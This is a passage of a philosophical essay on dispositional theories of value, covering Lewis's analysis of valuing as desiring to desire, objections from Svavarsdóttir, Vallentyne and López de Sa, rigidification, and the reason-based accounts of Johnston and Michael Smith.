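Ideal conditions may also differ from one value to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on Lewis's view it might be impossible to imagine several different values properly at once. The state of mind in which we fully appreciate a life of adventure could keep us from appreciating a settled one. Firth's observer has to imagine everything together, but Lewis's judges can consider values one at a time. This fits Lewis's belief that values are diverse and conflict in ways that no common measure can resolve.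 However, Ana may then find that calm and security are both values and still have no way to decide between them. Nolan notes that Lewis's 1989 paper doesn't explain how to balance one value against another.

### Who "we" are

The formula is about what "we" would value, and "we" can cover more or fewer people. On the narrowest reading, Ana speaks only for herself when she calls security a value. On a middle reading, she speaks for herself and others who would respond as she would. On the widest reading, she speaks for all humankind. On Nolan's interpretation, who counts as "we" may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the limiting case a speaker may be speaking only for himself.

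The narrow reading makes it easier for Ana to find out whether she is right, since she needs to consult only her own responses. But it brings back the relativism that Firth avoided by keeping "I" out of his analysis. The wide reading allows for genuine disagreement, but it makes every claim about value a bold conjecture about how billions of strangers would respond. In ordinary conversation, people probably assume that the other person would respond much as they do. That assumption is often true, but Lewis's theory has more trouble when it is false.

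### A link between value and motive with many conditions

Lewis's theory is naturalistic in that it needs only people and their psychology. He also calls it naturalistic because it defines value in non-evaluative terms. Nolan observes in *Values and morality* (2005) that explaining moral truth is a common challenge for materialists but is difficult for everyone else too.

The theory is also subjective, because it explains value by our attitudes, but people can still be mistaken about value. Someone may have imagined the thing poorly, or misjudged how she would respond if she imagined it better. If "we" includes other people, she may also be wrong about how they would respond. A whole village could want to want revenge and be wrong about its value, if no one there had properly imagined a life without feuds.

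The third label, internalist, needs the most qualification. Suppose that a clear head really is a value. Several further conditions must hold before this has any effect on what the addict does:

1. He is one of "us", and he is acquainted enough with a clear head to value it.
2. His desires match what he desires to desire, so that he wants a clear head.
3. No stronger desire outweighs this one.
4. He is rational enough to act on his desires, and his beliefs about how to satisfy them are true enough for him to succeed.

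The addict fails the second condition. Lewis accepts that the connection depends on many conditions, and thinks any simpler one would be unbelievable, given how often people fail to pursue what is good.

Michael Smith wanted a stronger link, one that fails only in people who are to that extent irrational. In a footnote to his own contribution to the symposium, Smith writes that he is not sure whether a theory of rightness derived from Lewis's theory would meet this standard, and that his reservations concern the kind of internalism it secures. He doesn't explain them there, but a problem could arise if someone believes that we would all want to want honesty if we imagined it fully, yet she doesn't want honesty, or even want to want it, because she hasn't imagined it fully herself. Lewis's definition doesn't imply that she is irrational, since she has a true belief about a disposition that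 is not active at the moment.

Peter Railton, as Smith describes him, doesn't think the link is conceptual. On this view, moral education gives many people both moral beliefs and, separately, a desire to act on them, which explains the evidence equally well. Lewis's position is between Smith's and Railton's. He needs so many conditions that much of what we observe in everyday life would look the same whether he or Railton was right. The clearest difference is that Lewis thinks people who meet all the conditions cannot be indifferent to a value, whereas for Railton their indifference would only show that their education had failed.

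### Whether full imagination could mislead us

Vivid imagination doesn't always improve judgement. A patient who pictures her operation in detail may no longer want it, although she needs it. Lewis partly avoids this problem by appealing to what we would desire to desire, since she can be too frightened to want the operation and still wish that she wanted it. Full acquaintance also includes imagining what would happen without the operation. Large numbers are a harder problem. We can imagine one trapped child vividly, but nobody can imagine a million children a million times as vividly, so a method based on imagination may favour whatever is easy to picture.

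But we can't call such a response distorted without some idea of what the undistorted response would be. Lewis denies that there is any gap between what is valuable and what we are disposed to value in ideal conditions. He argues, in a passage Svavarsdóttir quotes, that his theory explains why people investigating values ignore the possibility of such a gap, since "no such possibility exists". He asks anyone who disagrees to describe in detail a case where some specific thing is a value but we are not disposed to value it, or the reverse. Without the details, he finds the objection "bald and unconvincing".

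One of Svavarsdóttir's two challenges is a person who cares a great deal about having very clean and neat surroundings but doubts that neatness has much value. Lewis could answer that this person desires neatness without desiring to desire it, like the addict with his drug. That answer works for someone who finds her own tidiness tiresome, but less well for someone who is content to care about neatness, knows perfectly well what a neat room is like, and still wonders whether neatness matters. She seems to take seriously the possibility that Lewis says we ignore.

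Her other challenge is that religion can supply the details Lewis asks for. A believer might say that God made humility good, but that human beings are so proud that even the fullest imagination would not lead them to want to want it. Someone can understand this story without believing it. If the story makes sense, our ordinary concept of value allows something to be good even though full imagination would not lead us to want to want it, whether or not any such thing exists. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not successfully defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept, but that one might still defend it as a proposal to reform the concept.

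J. L. Mackie argued that ordinary talk about value is in error, because it assumes objective values that would attract anyone who knew of them, and there are none. Lewis grants that, strictly speaking, Mackie is right. What we are disposed to value depends on our psychology, which could have been different, so it can't meet every demand that people make on value. But he adds that, speaking more loosely, something may deserve a name imperfectly if it comes near enough and nothing comes nearer. He compares value to simultaneity. Physics has shown that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference, contrary to what people had assumed, yet few conclude that nothing is ever simultaneous with anything else. Lewis thinks it is largely a matter of temperament whether to announce that there are no values or to say calmly that value is a little different from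 what we thought, and he prefers the latter.

This is a reasonable way to treat a word, but how much we lose depends on which demand we give up. If we give up only the idea that values would attract every conceivable creature, we can carry on much as before. The loss is more serious if we must also give up the idea that a change in our own psychology could not alter what is good, and Lewis himself says that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to allowing this.

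### Wanting a desire for its side effects

The definition of valuing has a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed about ideal conditions. Frankfurt described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug, because he thinks it would help him understand his patients better. He desires to desire the drug, but he doesn't value it or even want to take it.

Counting only desires that a person wants for their own sake would solve this problem but exclude too much. The doctor would no longer count as valuing the drug, because he wants the craving as a means to understanding. Lewis's addict still wouldn't count as valuing it, because he hates his craving even apart from its costs. But a father who wants to go on wanting his daughter to be safe might say this is because she would be in more danger if he stopped caring. He wants this desire as a means, and he certainly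 values her safety.

A better repair would ask why the person wants to have the desire. The father wants to desire his daughter's safety for the sake of her safety, while the doctor wants to desire the drug for the sake of something else. This gets both cases right, but it seems to assume that the father already cares about his daughter's safety in a way the definition was meant to explain. It also fits the addict badly, since he doesn't yet want a clear head and so can't easily want anything for its sake. Lewis's definition therefore seems to describe a common feature of valuing, with exceptions that are hard to remove without using the idea of valuing again.

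A comment on the LessWrong essay *wanting to want* discusses two cases. Mimi is addicted to heroin and wants to stop wanting it, because it keeps her from other things she cares about. Larry is gay and wants not to be, because he believes homosexuality is wrong. The commenter argues that Larry really wants to do the right thing, and that his conflict would disappear if he knew he was doing nothing wrong. Mimi's conflict would remain however much she learned.

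Both of them have the second-order desires that Lewis's definition requires, so Larry currently values being straight. Lewis can still deny that being straight is a value for Larry. If Larry fully imagined a life with a man he loved, and a life spent suppressing that love, he might well stop wanting to change. This isn't guaranteed, because a strict upbringing could shape how he responds even to things he imagines perfectly. But the possibility shows why we should not treat a person's present wish to have different desires as settling what would be good for him.

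### Changing a desire and changing what one values

Suppose the thoughtful addict can choose between two treatments. One removes his craving and gives him a desire for a clear head. The other leaves the craving in place and makes him glad to have it, like Frankfurt's willing addict. Either treatment would end his inner conflict and leave him content.

Lewis's theory gives the addict a reason to choose the first treatment. He already desires to desire a clear head, and the treatment would make him desire one. If his second-order desire would survive full imaginative acquaintance, the treatment also brings him closer to something of real value. He has no such reason to choose the second treatment, which would change his desires about his desires, and so what he values. He would approve of it later, but only by a standard the treatment had given him.

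A desire to have different second-order desires would not supply the missing ground. Ben's wish that he valued opera did not amount to valuing it, and a wish to value the drug would not amount to valuing the drug. But a person could value the change itself. Ana can desire to desire that she come to care less about money, just as she can desire to desire security. The theory allows this, but she needs a separate favourable attitude to the change, which she can't derive from what she already values.

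Which kind of change Ana faces depends on how she regards her concern for security. She may have the concern without wanting to have it, as Smith has his distaste for grinning. In that case the treatment removes a desire she never desired to have, and if she also wishes she were calmer, she has a good reason to take it. But she may instead want to be someone who cares about her family's security. If the treatment then weakened only the first-order desire, she would sit at home feeling calm, no longer care about the savings, and wish that she did. Her situation would be the reverse of the addict's, and she would hardly be glad. Since she will in fact be glad, the treatment must also remove her wish to care, which was her reason to refuse.

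## Whether altering our dispositions would alter what is good

Ana's treatment changes only one person. Suppose instead that a drug got into the water supply and changed all of us, so that we came to want to want something vile, such as torture for fun. If values are whatever we are disposed to value, the drug would seem to make torture good. Whether a dispositional theory implies this depends on how necessary the connection is between being a value and being something we would value, which is the last of Lewis's five questions.

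### The drug in the water

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, calls this the problem of "depraved reactions". In his example, a change in the atmosphere leads people to approve of torture. The argument has four steps:

1. In every possible situation, the values are whatever the people in that situation would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value.
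2. In some possible situation, a drug has disposed everyone to value torture for fun, even under ideal conditions.
3. So torture for fun would be a value in that situation.
4. But torture for fun would not be a value there.

Steps 1 and 2 imply step 3, which step 4 contradicts. A defender of the dispositional theory therefore has to reject step 1, step 2 or step 4.

One might reject step 2 because drugged people are not in ideal conditions. On Lewis's theory, the judges must imagine torture as fully as people can, including what it is like for the victim, and perhaps anyone who did that would recoil. But we can suppose that the drug is stronger, and the more vividly people imagine the victim's pain, the more they want to want it. We could require ideal judges to be sober, but Vallentyne points out that an evolutionary mutation or different laws of nature could have the same effect as the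 drug, and someone born with such a mutation has no sober state to return to. He allows that the problem shrinks if the judges must also be benevolent. But benevolence is a moral quality, so requiring it brings back Wright's difficulty about the morally suitable judge.

Vallentyne thinks the ideal observer theory avoids the problem, because the same imagined judge assesses every action in every world. This seems right if we describe the judge completely. But Firth describes his observer as "otherwise human" and normal, and in the drugged world a taste for torture is normal. Firth would need to add that he means normal for people as we know them.

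Someone who rejects step 4 accepts that torture would be good in the drugged world. Vallentyne says this strikes us as crazy, at least as a claim about the facts. He finds it less implausible if we are only assessing the drugged people from their own point of view, as when we say someone did well by her own standards.

### Rigidifying

That leaves step 1, which uses the dispositions people have in each situation as the standard for that situation. A theorist can instead say that something is a value, in any possible situation, if and only if we *as we actually are* would be disposed to value it. This is called rigidifying, and the word "actually" ties the standard to our own dispositions even when we discuss people with different ones. The drugged people would value torture, but we would not, so torture is not a value in their world.

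Vallentyne compares this with a view of the word "water" that derives from Saul Kripke. On this view, we use "water" for anything with the chemical structure of the clear stuff in our rivers, which is H₂O. If the rivers of another world contained a different clear liquid, it would not be water. We use the rivers only to pick out the substance, and on a rigidified theory we use our dispositions only to pick out what is good.

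The table gives the rigidified theory's answers to the question "Is torture for fun a value?"

| World whose dispositions fix the meaning of "value" | Judging our world | Judging the drugged world |
|---|---|---|
| Our world | No | No |
| The drugged world | Yes | Yes |

We speak from the top row. Without the word "actually", each world would have its own standard, so both rows would read "No" and then "Yes". Rigidifying changes the top-right answer, our judgement of the drugged world, from "Yes" to "No". Step 3 therefore no longer follows, and we can say that torture would be just as bad if everyone wanted to want it.

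The answer at the bottom right is "Yes" with or without the device. Suppose the drugged people define values exactly as we do, as whatever "we, as we actually are" would be disposed to value. When they say "we" and "actually", they refer to themselves and their own world, so they speak truly when they call torture a value.

López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, sets out what this means for Lewis's fifth question. If the rigidified theory is right, we can know without investigation that values are what we are disposed to value, because that is how we fixed what "value" refers to. But this isn't a necessary truth, since it is false of the drugged world. Only the version with "actually" is true in every possible situation. If the theory without "actually" is right, then that version is true in every possible situation, and the rigidified version is true only in some.

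Rigidifying may also concede more to objectivism than its users intend. Suppose that failing to maximise happiness is what makes us disapprove of an act under ideal conditions. Then on a rigidified theory, acts that fail to maximise happiness are wrong in every world, whatever anyone there feels about them. Vallentyne concludes that wrongness simply is the failure to maximise happiness, and that the theory is really a form of objectivism. He assumes that two properties are identical if nothing could have one without the other, which some philosophers would deny. But even they would have to agree that, in the drugged world, nobody's approval affects whether torture is wrong.

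### Why Lewis was still uncomfortable

Lewis says that his theory does "not quite" imply that different dispositions would have meant different values, though it comes too close for comfort. The top row of the table justifies the "not quite", and the bottom row justifies the discomfort. The drugged people may reason as well as we do and use the word "value" by the same rule. Each group can use the formula to show that the other is depraved.

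Tim Henning has proposed a similar theory, on which moral words refer to objective properties but our attitudes determine which properties those are. *Moral Judgments, 2Dism, and Attitudinal Commitments* (2011), a blog post about Henning's paper, calls this part of it "a cheap technical fix". The post argues that a whole community could be wrong about what is good even with full information and full powers of imagination, and that we would be mistaken if our own community steadily took suffering to be an end in itself.

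A rigidified theory lets us say this about other people but not about ourselves. If historians discovered that our concern for strangers resulted from someone drugging our water ten thousand years ago, many people would want to know whether the concern was still justified. On the rigidified theory, there is nothing further to find out, because our dispositions set the standard however we came to have them.

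Disagreement also raises a problem. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants are less prone to sympathy and more prone to guilt than we are. Suppose we use "right" for whatever maximises happiness and they use it for keeping certain duties. Most people would say the two groups disagree about what is right. But if the word works like "water", it refers to one property when we use it and to another when they do, so both groups can be correct and neither contradicts the other. Henning replies that the two groups share the same kind of pursuit, and that both words refer to whatever best satisfies it. The post answers that nobody who knew what each group was ultimately pursuing could believe this.

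Lewis can reply as he does to Mackie, that what we are disposed to value comes near enough to deserve the name "value". He can also point out that every theory that explains value by human psychology has this problem, since human psychology could have been different. Refining the definition won't remove the problem; we would have to find values that don't depend on how we respond, or show that reason requires certain responses. Michael Smith hopes for the latter, and objects that if we merely dislike our uncaring possible selves, our dislike is arbitrary.

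I find the defence reasonable as a claim about the word "value", but less reassuring for someone about to drink the water.

### Accepting that values would change

López de Sa rejects step 4. He thinks that values are what he calls flexible properties, which depend, in each possible situation, on how people in that situation are disposed to respond. His first example is a change in our sense of humour so complete that *The Simpsons* no longer tends to amuse anyone. Gerald Lang suggested that we would not take very seriously the idea that it would still be funny, and López de Sa agrees. Being funny still differs from getting a laugh on a particular day, because a funny programme can fail to amuse people who are tired.

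He then argues that goodness works the same way. His example is a lie his friend Santi tells him, which he is disposed to value on reflection. If he had been stricter about lying, he would not have been disposed to value it, and his intuition is that the lie would then not have been good. He knows many people say they don't share this intuition and offers two considerations that might change their minds.

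The first concerns motivation. López de Sa thinks that, necessarily, if something is good, we would desire it under suitable reflective conditions, leaving aside weakness of will. On the rigidified theory, kindness is still good in the drugged world, but the people there might not desire it no matter how long they reflected. The link between value and motive then holds only for people disposed as we are. That link was one of the main attractions of dispositional theories, and a theorist who rigidifies to escape the drug argument has to accept a weaker version of it.

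The philosopher John McDowell compared values to colours to explain how they could be real and yet bound to appeal to us. *Values vs. secondary qualities* (López de Sa, 2006) argues that he can secure either the reality of values or their necessary appeal, but not both. A defender of real values could answer that the drugged people have lost the capacity to recognise what is good, so their indifference to kindness is not evidence about whether kindness is good. That seems fair, but the defender then has to describe this capacity without simply defining it as the capacity to respond to the right things.

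The second consideration uses Mark Johnston's argument about explanation. If being funny were a real property, we could cite it to explain why people are disposed to laugh at certain things. But we cite something else, such as the way a joke leads us to expect a connection between ideas and then disappoints us. López de Sa thinks we also would not cite the goodness of things to explain why we are disposed to value them.

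He concedes that neither consideration refutes his opponents, because both rely on intuitions they may reject. His choice of example also helps him. It is easy to believe that a friend's lie would have been worse if he had minded lying more, but much harder to believe that torture would be better if we all wanted to want it. Perhaps "funny" and "cruel" work differently, in which case a single answer to Lewis's fifth question would be wrong for one of them.

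López de Sa thinks Lewis shares his intuitions, but Lewis's "not quite" is evidence against this. If values were flexible, different dispositions would mean different values, and Lewis would have had no reason to say "not quite".

### If ideal judges disagree

The drugged people all respond alike, but real people might differ even under ideal conditions. If they do, either there may be no values at all, or value divides into values for me and values for you, with no common subject. Egan (2012) discusses this dilemma, which is behind Lewis's fourth question, in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*.

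Lewis's solution is a compromise between the wide and narrow readings of "we". In a passage that Marques quotes in *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law* (2019), Lewis first takes "we" to mean all mankind, then everyone nowadays if that is too many, and in the last resort only himself. His claim is "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise", so people whose dispositions turn out to differ are still not talking about the same thing.

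Vallentyne is less worried about limited disagreement among the judges. As on Firth's analysis, a policy they disagreed about would be neither permissible nor impermissible. Common sense has no such category, but he thinks common sense may be mistaken. He agrees that the theory becomes implausible if too many cases fall into this category.

Egan's solution uses Lewis's idea of de se attitudes. The belief that Paris is in France is true for everyone in our world if it is true for anyone. But Ana and her husband can both have the belief expressed by "I am hungry" when only one of them is right. Egan proposes that beliefs about value are of this second kind. To believe that security is a value is, roughly, to believe oneself to be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Everyone who has this belief believes the same thing about herself, so their beliefs still have a common subject.

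One worry is that people with different dispositions might not disagree about value, just as two people don't disagree when one is hungry and the other is not. *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?* (Egan, 2021) suggests an answer with the example of Vegemite, a salty spread. If Ana says "I am hungry", her husband can accept what she says without being hungry. But if she says "Vegemite is tasty", he can sincerely accept it only if he takes himself to be disposed to enjoy the taste. Someone who makes a claim about value similarly asks the listener to be like her, and he can refuse.

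Marques thinks we can explain this much conflict without a special theory of belief. On her view, two speakers with different standards refer to different value properties, so what they literally say may be compatible. But a speaker who calls something good also conveys an attitude and suggests that her listener shares it, and the speakers can clash over that.

Under either theory, we would be in conflict with the drugged people if we could talk to them, because they would call torture good and we would refuse to agree. But neither theory implies that they have made a mistake. Egan says explicitly that nothing in the world makes a belief about value true for everybody, so we can reject their claim even though they are right, for themselves, to make it. That describes an argument about Vegemite well, but it leaves out what most of us would most want to say to torturers, which is that they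 are mistaken.

### "Actually" and "now"

The argument imagines a drug in the water of another possible world, but someone could also put it in our own reservoirs next Tuesday. We would then actually have one set of dispositions on Monday and another on Wednesday, and the phrase "what we are actually disposed to value" doesn't specify which set to use. A theorist could rigidify to the actual world and still let the standard change over time. On that theory, torture would be bad in the other world, whatever its inhabitants think, but would become good here on Tuesday.

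To prevent this, we have to fix a time as well as a world, for example by saying "what we are actually disposed to value now". On Vallentyne's definition, a theory is rigid only if it uses the same dispositions for every world and every time. But a person can have a reason to fix one without having a reason to fix the other. Lewis's "nowadays" doesn't settle the matter, because it limits which people he is speaking for and doesn't cover what happens when those same people change.

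"Now" also refers to the time at which it is used. If we replaced the two worlds in the table with Monday and Wednesday, the pattern of answers would be the same. On Monday we could truly say that torture will still be bad on Wednesday, and on Wednesday we could truly say that it had been good all along. The cases differ in practice because nobody travels from our world to the drugged one, but everyone who survives from Monday to Wednesday will move from the top row to the bottom.

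Ana is in this position. Before her treatment she says security matters a great deal, and afterwards she says it matters rather little. If each remark is about her dispositions at the time, both are true and she has nothing to take back, just as the sun coming out later doesn't make an earlier remark that "it is raining now" mistaken. On Egan's theory she can also be right both times, but she has changed her mind about a single claim. He contrasts this with John MacFarlane's relativism, on which the truth of a claim depends partly on the standards of whoever is assessing it. If we applied that view to Ana, she would have to retract her earlier remark after the treatment, even though she had been right to make it.

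She could instead judge her whole life by the dispositions she has before the treatment. This protects what she cares about, but it would also protect things that are not worth keeping. A man brought up to despise foreigners might lose his contempt after working with them for years. If he would have respected them all along under ideal conditions, the change is an improvement even by his earlier dispositions. But if his contempt would have survived full information and the most vivid imagination, the change was a loss by his earlier dispositions and a gain by his later ones. The words "actually" and "now" don't settle which date he should choose, and if he chooses the earlier one because it preserves what he then valued, he has already used the standard he was trying to justify.

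## Johnston and Michael Smith on approval that answers to reasons

The man who grew up despising foreigners has different dispositions before and after he works with them, and he can't tell from either set which to trust. But he can ask whether foreigners have done anything to deserve contempt. Mark Johnston and Michael Smith, Lewis's fellow contributors to the 1989 symposium, both make value depend on questions of this kind. They still link value to our responses, but they think a response counts only if good reasons support it.

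### Johnston's formula

In his symposium paper, Johnston proposes that something is a value if and only if substantive reason is on the side of valuing it. He contrasts substantive reason with a thinner idea of reason that concerns only the choice of means. Philippa Foot relied on the thinner idea when she wrote that in an irrational action a man "in some way defeats his own purposes". By that standard, a man who goes hungry to enlarge his collection of bottle tops is perfectly rational if he buys them carefully. Substantive reason also applies to his ends, so we can call him unreasonable for putting bottle tops before food, even though his planning is faultless.

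For the formula to work, valuing has to be an attitude that a person can hold for reasons. People don't hold cravings for reasons, but someone who values a friendship can usually say what she values in it, and she may stop valuing it if she learns that her friend has been lying to her. This distinction helps with the case of Frankfurt's doctor, who has a reason to want a craving for his patients' drug but no reason to value the drug.

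The formula also requires us to judge well, which Lewis's imaginative acquaintance doesn't ensure, since we can imagine a thing fully and still judge it badly. Suppose that everyone who imagined poverty as fully as they could would panic, and would want to want every spare coin locked away. Hoarding would then be a value on Lewis's theory, but on Johnston's we could still ask whether the danger was great enough to justify it. Lewis can answer that full acquaintance with a miser's life would cure the panic. Perhaps it would, but Johnston's theory doesn't depend on that.

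Johnston means the equivalence to be knowable a priori, without any study of how people behave. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, quotes Johnston's original definition of response-dependent concepts, which allows for their "interdependence with" concepts of our responses as well as one-way dependence. "Parent" and "child" are interdependent in this way. Anyone who understands both words knows that a person is a parent if and only if she has a child, but neither word is more basic than the other.

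The equivalence also does not reduce value to psychology. Even if a psychologist discovered what everyone would value in every possible condition, whether they had reason to value it would still be an open question. This is the main difference from Lewis, who wanted to define value in non-evaluative terms.

### Whether the circle does any harm

Critics can object that such an account is circular, and the circularity might come from the attitude it appeals to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if desiring something involves thinking it good, then analyzing goodness as what it is fitting to desire seems circular. Valuing something surely involves thinking it good, more clearly than desiring it does.

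We can test whether a circular definition is harmful by asking if we must settle its left-hand side before we can check its right. Suppose we define a corked wine as one that Maria knows to be corked. To confirm that she knows this, we must first confirm that the wine is corked, so the definition doesn't help us find corked wine. If we instead define it as wine that tastes corked to Maria, we can just ask her. The word "corked" is still on both sides, but on the right it only describes her experience. Yates makes a similar point about the view that a thing is good if and only if we would judge it good. The second "good" helps identify a state of mind, so the definition is circular as an account of the concept but needn't be circular as an account of what goodness is.

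He contrasts this with a theory on which someone has a belief if and only if a suitable interpreter would attribute that belief to him. Attributing a belief means believing something, so this theory presupposes the facts it is meant to explain.

"Valuing" passes the test, since we can find out that Ana values security without first deciding whether security is good. "Reason" is harder. We can list reasons for valuing her savings without calling them good: they would pay for a doctor, or for food after a bad harvest. But when we decide how heavily these reasons weigh against her sleepless nights, we will probably draw on our views about what is valuable. Someone with bad values therefore can't be sure of getting the right answer by applying Johnston's formula.

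Yates also doubts that anyone can know a circular equivalence of this sort a priori. He thinks we could do so only if "good" simply expressed the concept of a disposition, which it can't do if we need "good" to describe the disposition. The example of parents and children suggests that this is too strict, at least for an equivalence between two normative ideas. A related worry is that if "substantive reason" only means whatever it takes to value the right things, the equivalence is true but we learn nothing from it.

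I'd say it teaches something even so, because it rules some views out.

Nothing becomes valuable just because everyone loves it, so a drug that made us all love torture would not by itself give us any reason to value torture. Svavarsdóttir's believer can also say that humility is good even if people are too proud to want to want it, however fully they imagine it, because there may still be reason to value it. Lewis's definition rules this out.

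### The missing explanation

Johnston later argued that few of our concepts are response-dependent in the sense that they stand for dispositions to produce responses in us. His "missing explanation" argument appears in several papers, including *Objectivity Refigured* (1993). Yates sets it out for colour, and the version for value goes like this:

1. We are disposed to value some things, under ideal conditions, because they are good.
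2. Suppose that, a priori and necessarily, a thing is good if and only if we are disposed to value it under ideal conditions.
3. If two statements are equivalent in that way, then replacing one with the other should not turn a true explanation into one that we can reject without investigation.
4. But making the replacement in step 1 gives "we are disposed to value some things, under ideal conditions, because we are disposed to value them under ideal conditions". Nothing explains itself, so we can reject this at once.

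If the principle in step 3 is sound, we have to give up either the explanation in step 1 or the equivalence in step 2. Johnston keeps the explanation, while López de Sa, who used the same argument to defend flexible values, gives it up.

Alexander Miller's *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) concludes that Johnston is still some way from refuting the theories he attacks. Miller questions step 3, arguing that these equivalences aren't claims that the two sides have the same content. Yates thinks this misses the point, because he doubts that we could know such an equivalence a priori unless its two sides had the same content.

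Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit accept the principle but find an ambiguity in the explanation. If we ask why a thing is disposed to look red, we may want to know what gives it that disposition, or why it looks red when someone sees it. The same ambiguity arises when we ask why Ana's sister values the local clinic. "Because it is the kind of thing we would value under ideal conditions" doesn't explain why the clinic is disposed to be valued under those conditions. But it tells us at least something about why she values it today, since it implies that her response isn't a passing mood, just as "it was fragile" tells us something about why a glass broke.

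Johnston replied that, at least for colours, we need the more demanding explanation. Yates adds that even the less demanding one may be false. If a fragile glass must break when someone strikes it in the right circumstances, its fragility may not be distinct enough from the breaking to cause it.

The argument seems less threatening for value than for colour. We think we see things as red because they are red, but Ana's sister can explain her attitude completely by saying that the clinic heals people. The argument also does less damage to Johnston's own formula than to Lewis's. If we replace "it is good" with "there is reason to value it", step 1 becomes the claim that we would value some things under ideal conditions because there is reason to value them. That could well be true, and it would be empty only if we went on to define a reason for valuing as whatever would lead us to value the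 thing.

Johnston moved further from dispositional theories. In "The Authority of Affect" (2001), he argued that in favourable conditions we literally sense objective values through some of our feelings. On this view, someone who has never been moved by a thing is ignorant of its particular values. In "Sensing Values?" (2001), Wedgwood replied that a dispositional theory might explain Johnston's starting assumptions equally well. The difference would matter to Ana because, if her anxiety about money is partly a way of sensing how much security is worth, the treatment could take away evidence of that worth as well as distress.

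### Smith's three claims

Smith's account of reasons starts instead from the conflict between moral belief and motive that he calls the moral problem. Many philosophers avoid this conflict by rejecting one of three claims. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer deny that moral judgements express beliefs, and so does R. M. Hare, who compares the judgements to commands. Foot, Peter Railton and T. M. Scanlon deny that moral judgements are necessarily connected with motives, and John McDowell and Mark Platts deny that motives require desires.

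Smith wants to keep all three claims, and he argues that our grounds for thinking that moral judgements express beliefs also support their connection with motives. If one person calls an act morally worthwhile and another says it isn't, we assume that at least one of them is mistaken, and each can ask the other for reasons. We are more willing to put it down to taste when people disagree about whether Turner was a better painter than Pollock. Smith concludes that in ethics we are looking for reasons that would convince any rational creature. If moral beliefs are connected with motives as he thinks, the reasons that support the belief should support the motive too. He therefore needs to show that we do think moral motives need this kind of support.

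### Leningrad, justice and constant grinning

Foot thought we don't need it. She remarked that we tend to panic at the idea that we, or other people, might stop caring about what we care about. But during the siege of Leningrad, the citizens did not panic at the thought that only their shared love of the city kept the Germans out. She asked why people who care about liberty and justice couldn't likewise be volunteers who simply love the same ends.

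Smith rejects this comparison. A citizen is content to explain her love of Leningrad by her upbringing, but someone fighting for justice thinks that justice merits his concern and that he could be wrong about this.

Smith therefore thinks the panic should come from the thought that our concern for justice has no justification, and that we could stop caring without making any mistake, rather than from the concern's contingency. The concern is contingent, since we might not have been rational at all, but a contingent concern can still be justified. Similarly, if we discovered that our concern for strangers came from a drug in the water ten thousand years ago, we would learn where the concern came from, but we could still ask whether strangers merit it.

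Suppose one person cares about justice and himself, and another cares only about himself. If neither has better reasons than the other, Smith thinks the first can dislike the second but can't properly disapprove of him. Dislikes are partly facts about the person who has them, and nobody has to take them very seriously. If Smith's concern for justice is just a dislike of unfair people, then it seems he should be as ready to consider losing it as he is to consider losing his dislike of constant grinning.

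This lets us sort modifications into changes we can accept with indifference and changes that would be mistakes by our present standards. However, our unwillingness to change doesn't reliably show which kind we face. A mother would be horrified at the prospect of losing her love for her daughter, although she doesn't think other parents are mistaken to love their own children more. Likewise, most citizens of Leningrad would probably have refused a pill that made them love Berlin.

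Smith could reply that anyone in the mother's position would have reason to love that child, so her love isn't arbitrary. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning a person who has spent her life in Leningrad may have reason to love Leningrad, which weakens the contrast between the city and justice.

### What reason would have to require

Simon Blackburn called the hope of proving that nasty people are unreasonable "the holy grail of moral philosophy". He thought such people may be selfish or malignant without reasoning badly. Smith answers that being malignant is one way of being insensitive to good reasons, because otherwise calling someone malignant would no more criticize him than saying that he comes from Berlin.

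To show what a requirement of reason could look like, Smith begins with means and ends. If it is desirable for someone to do one thing, and she can do it by doing another, then the other is desirable too, at least as a means. A person who believes the first two claims but doesn't believe the third is violating a norm of reason, and so is a person who has no desire to take the means. Smith then offers a moral principle with the same structure, which he calls limited altruism:

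*If someone is in pain and you can relieve that pain by doing something, then it is desirable, other things being equal, that you do it.*

If this principle is valid, someone who knows that she can relieve a stranger's pain but has no desire to do so also violates a norm of reason. On Smith's account, the ideal conditions are those in which the agent has deliberated in accordance with principles like this one, and an act is right if and only if the agent would then desire to do it. If the principles are valid for everyone, all rational creatures who deliberated this way would share the desire.

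Smith accepts that if no such principles are valid, then strictly speaking no act is right. In that case, we might have to settle for a relativistic account of rightness.

In a passage Smith quotes, Lewis warns that "it won't help to juggle terms" by calling the disposition to value genuine values a part of rationality. Smith disagrees, pointing out that when we answer "12" to "What is 7 + 5?", we also rely in the end on dispositions we have to take for granted, and we don't conclude that arithmetic is arbitrary. He cites Johnston's paper for the idea that such basic dispositions need not be arbitrary.

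The comparison shows that a justification can end somewhere without being worthless, but not that it ends at limited altruism. Someone who thinks 7 + 5 is 11 will soon contradict himself or pay the wrong amount in a shop, whereas a consistent egoist may never run into trouble he would recognise as such.

The demand for universal reasons is even harder to meet when people differ in temperament. Yates reports Mark LeBar's suggestion that if the different psychology of people on Moral Twin Earth justifies their different judgements, it would be chauvinistic to insist on ours. This applies in a small way to Ana, since someone who can't sleep while she is in debt seems to have a reason to save that a calmer person lacks. Smith can accept this much by saying that reason requires the same of anyone with Ana's temperament, but that helps less when the treatment would change her temperament.

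### Lillehammer's regress

Hallvard Lillehammer raises a more general difficulty about what makes some conditions the right ones for judging. He targets the view that reasons to act depend on how people would respond in favourable conditions and don't exist independently of those responses. An example is Smith's later theory, in which an idealised self advises the actual one and fully informed agents would converge on the same desires.

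In *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* (1999), Lillehammer argues that ordinary talk about reasons assumes that they don't depend on our responses. If he is right, a dispositional theory can't be an account of what we already mean, and has to be a proposal for revising it. Lillehammer (2000), in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, then asks whether the revised theory would work. The theorist has to explain why responses in the favourable conditions give us reasons when responses in other conditions, such as drunkenness, do not. Lillehammer considers three explanations:

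- The favourable conditions lead people to endorse ends that there is already reason to pursue. In that case the reasons came first, and the dispositional theory is false.
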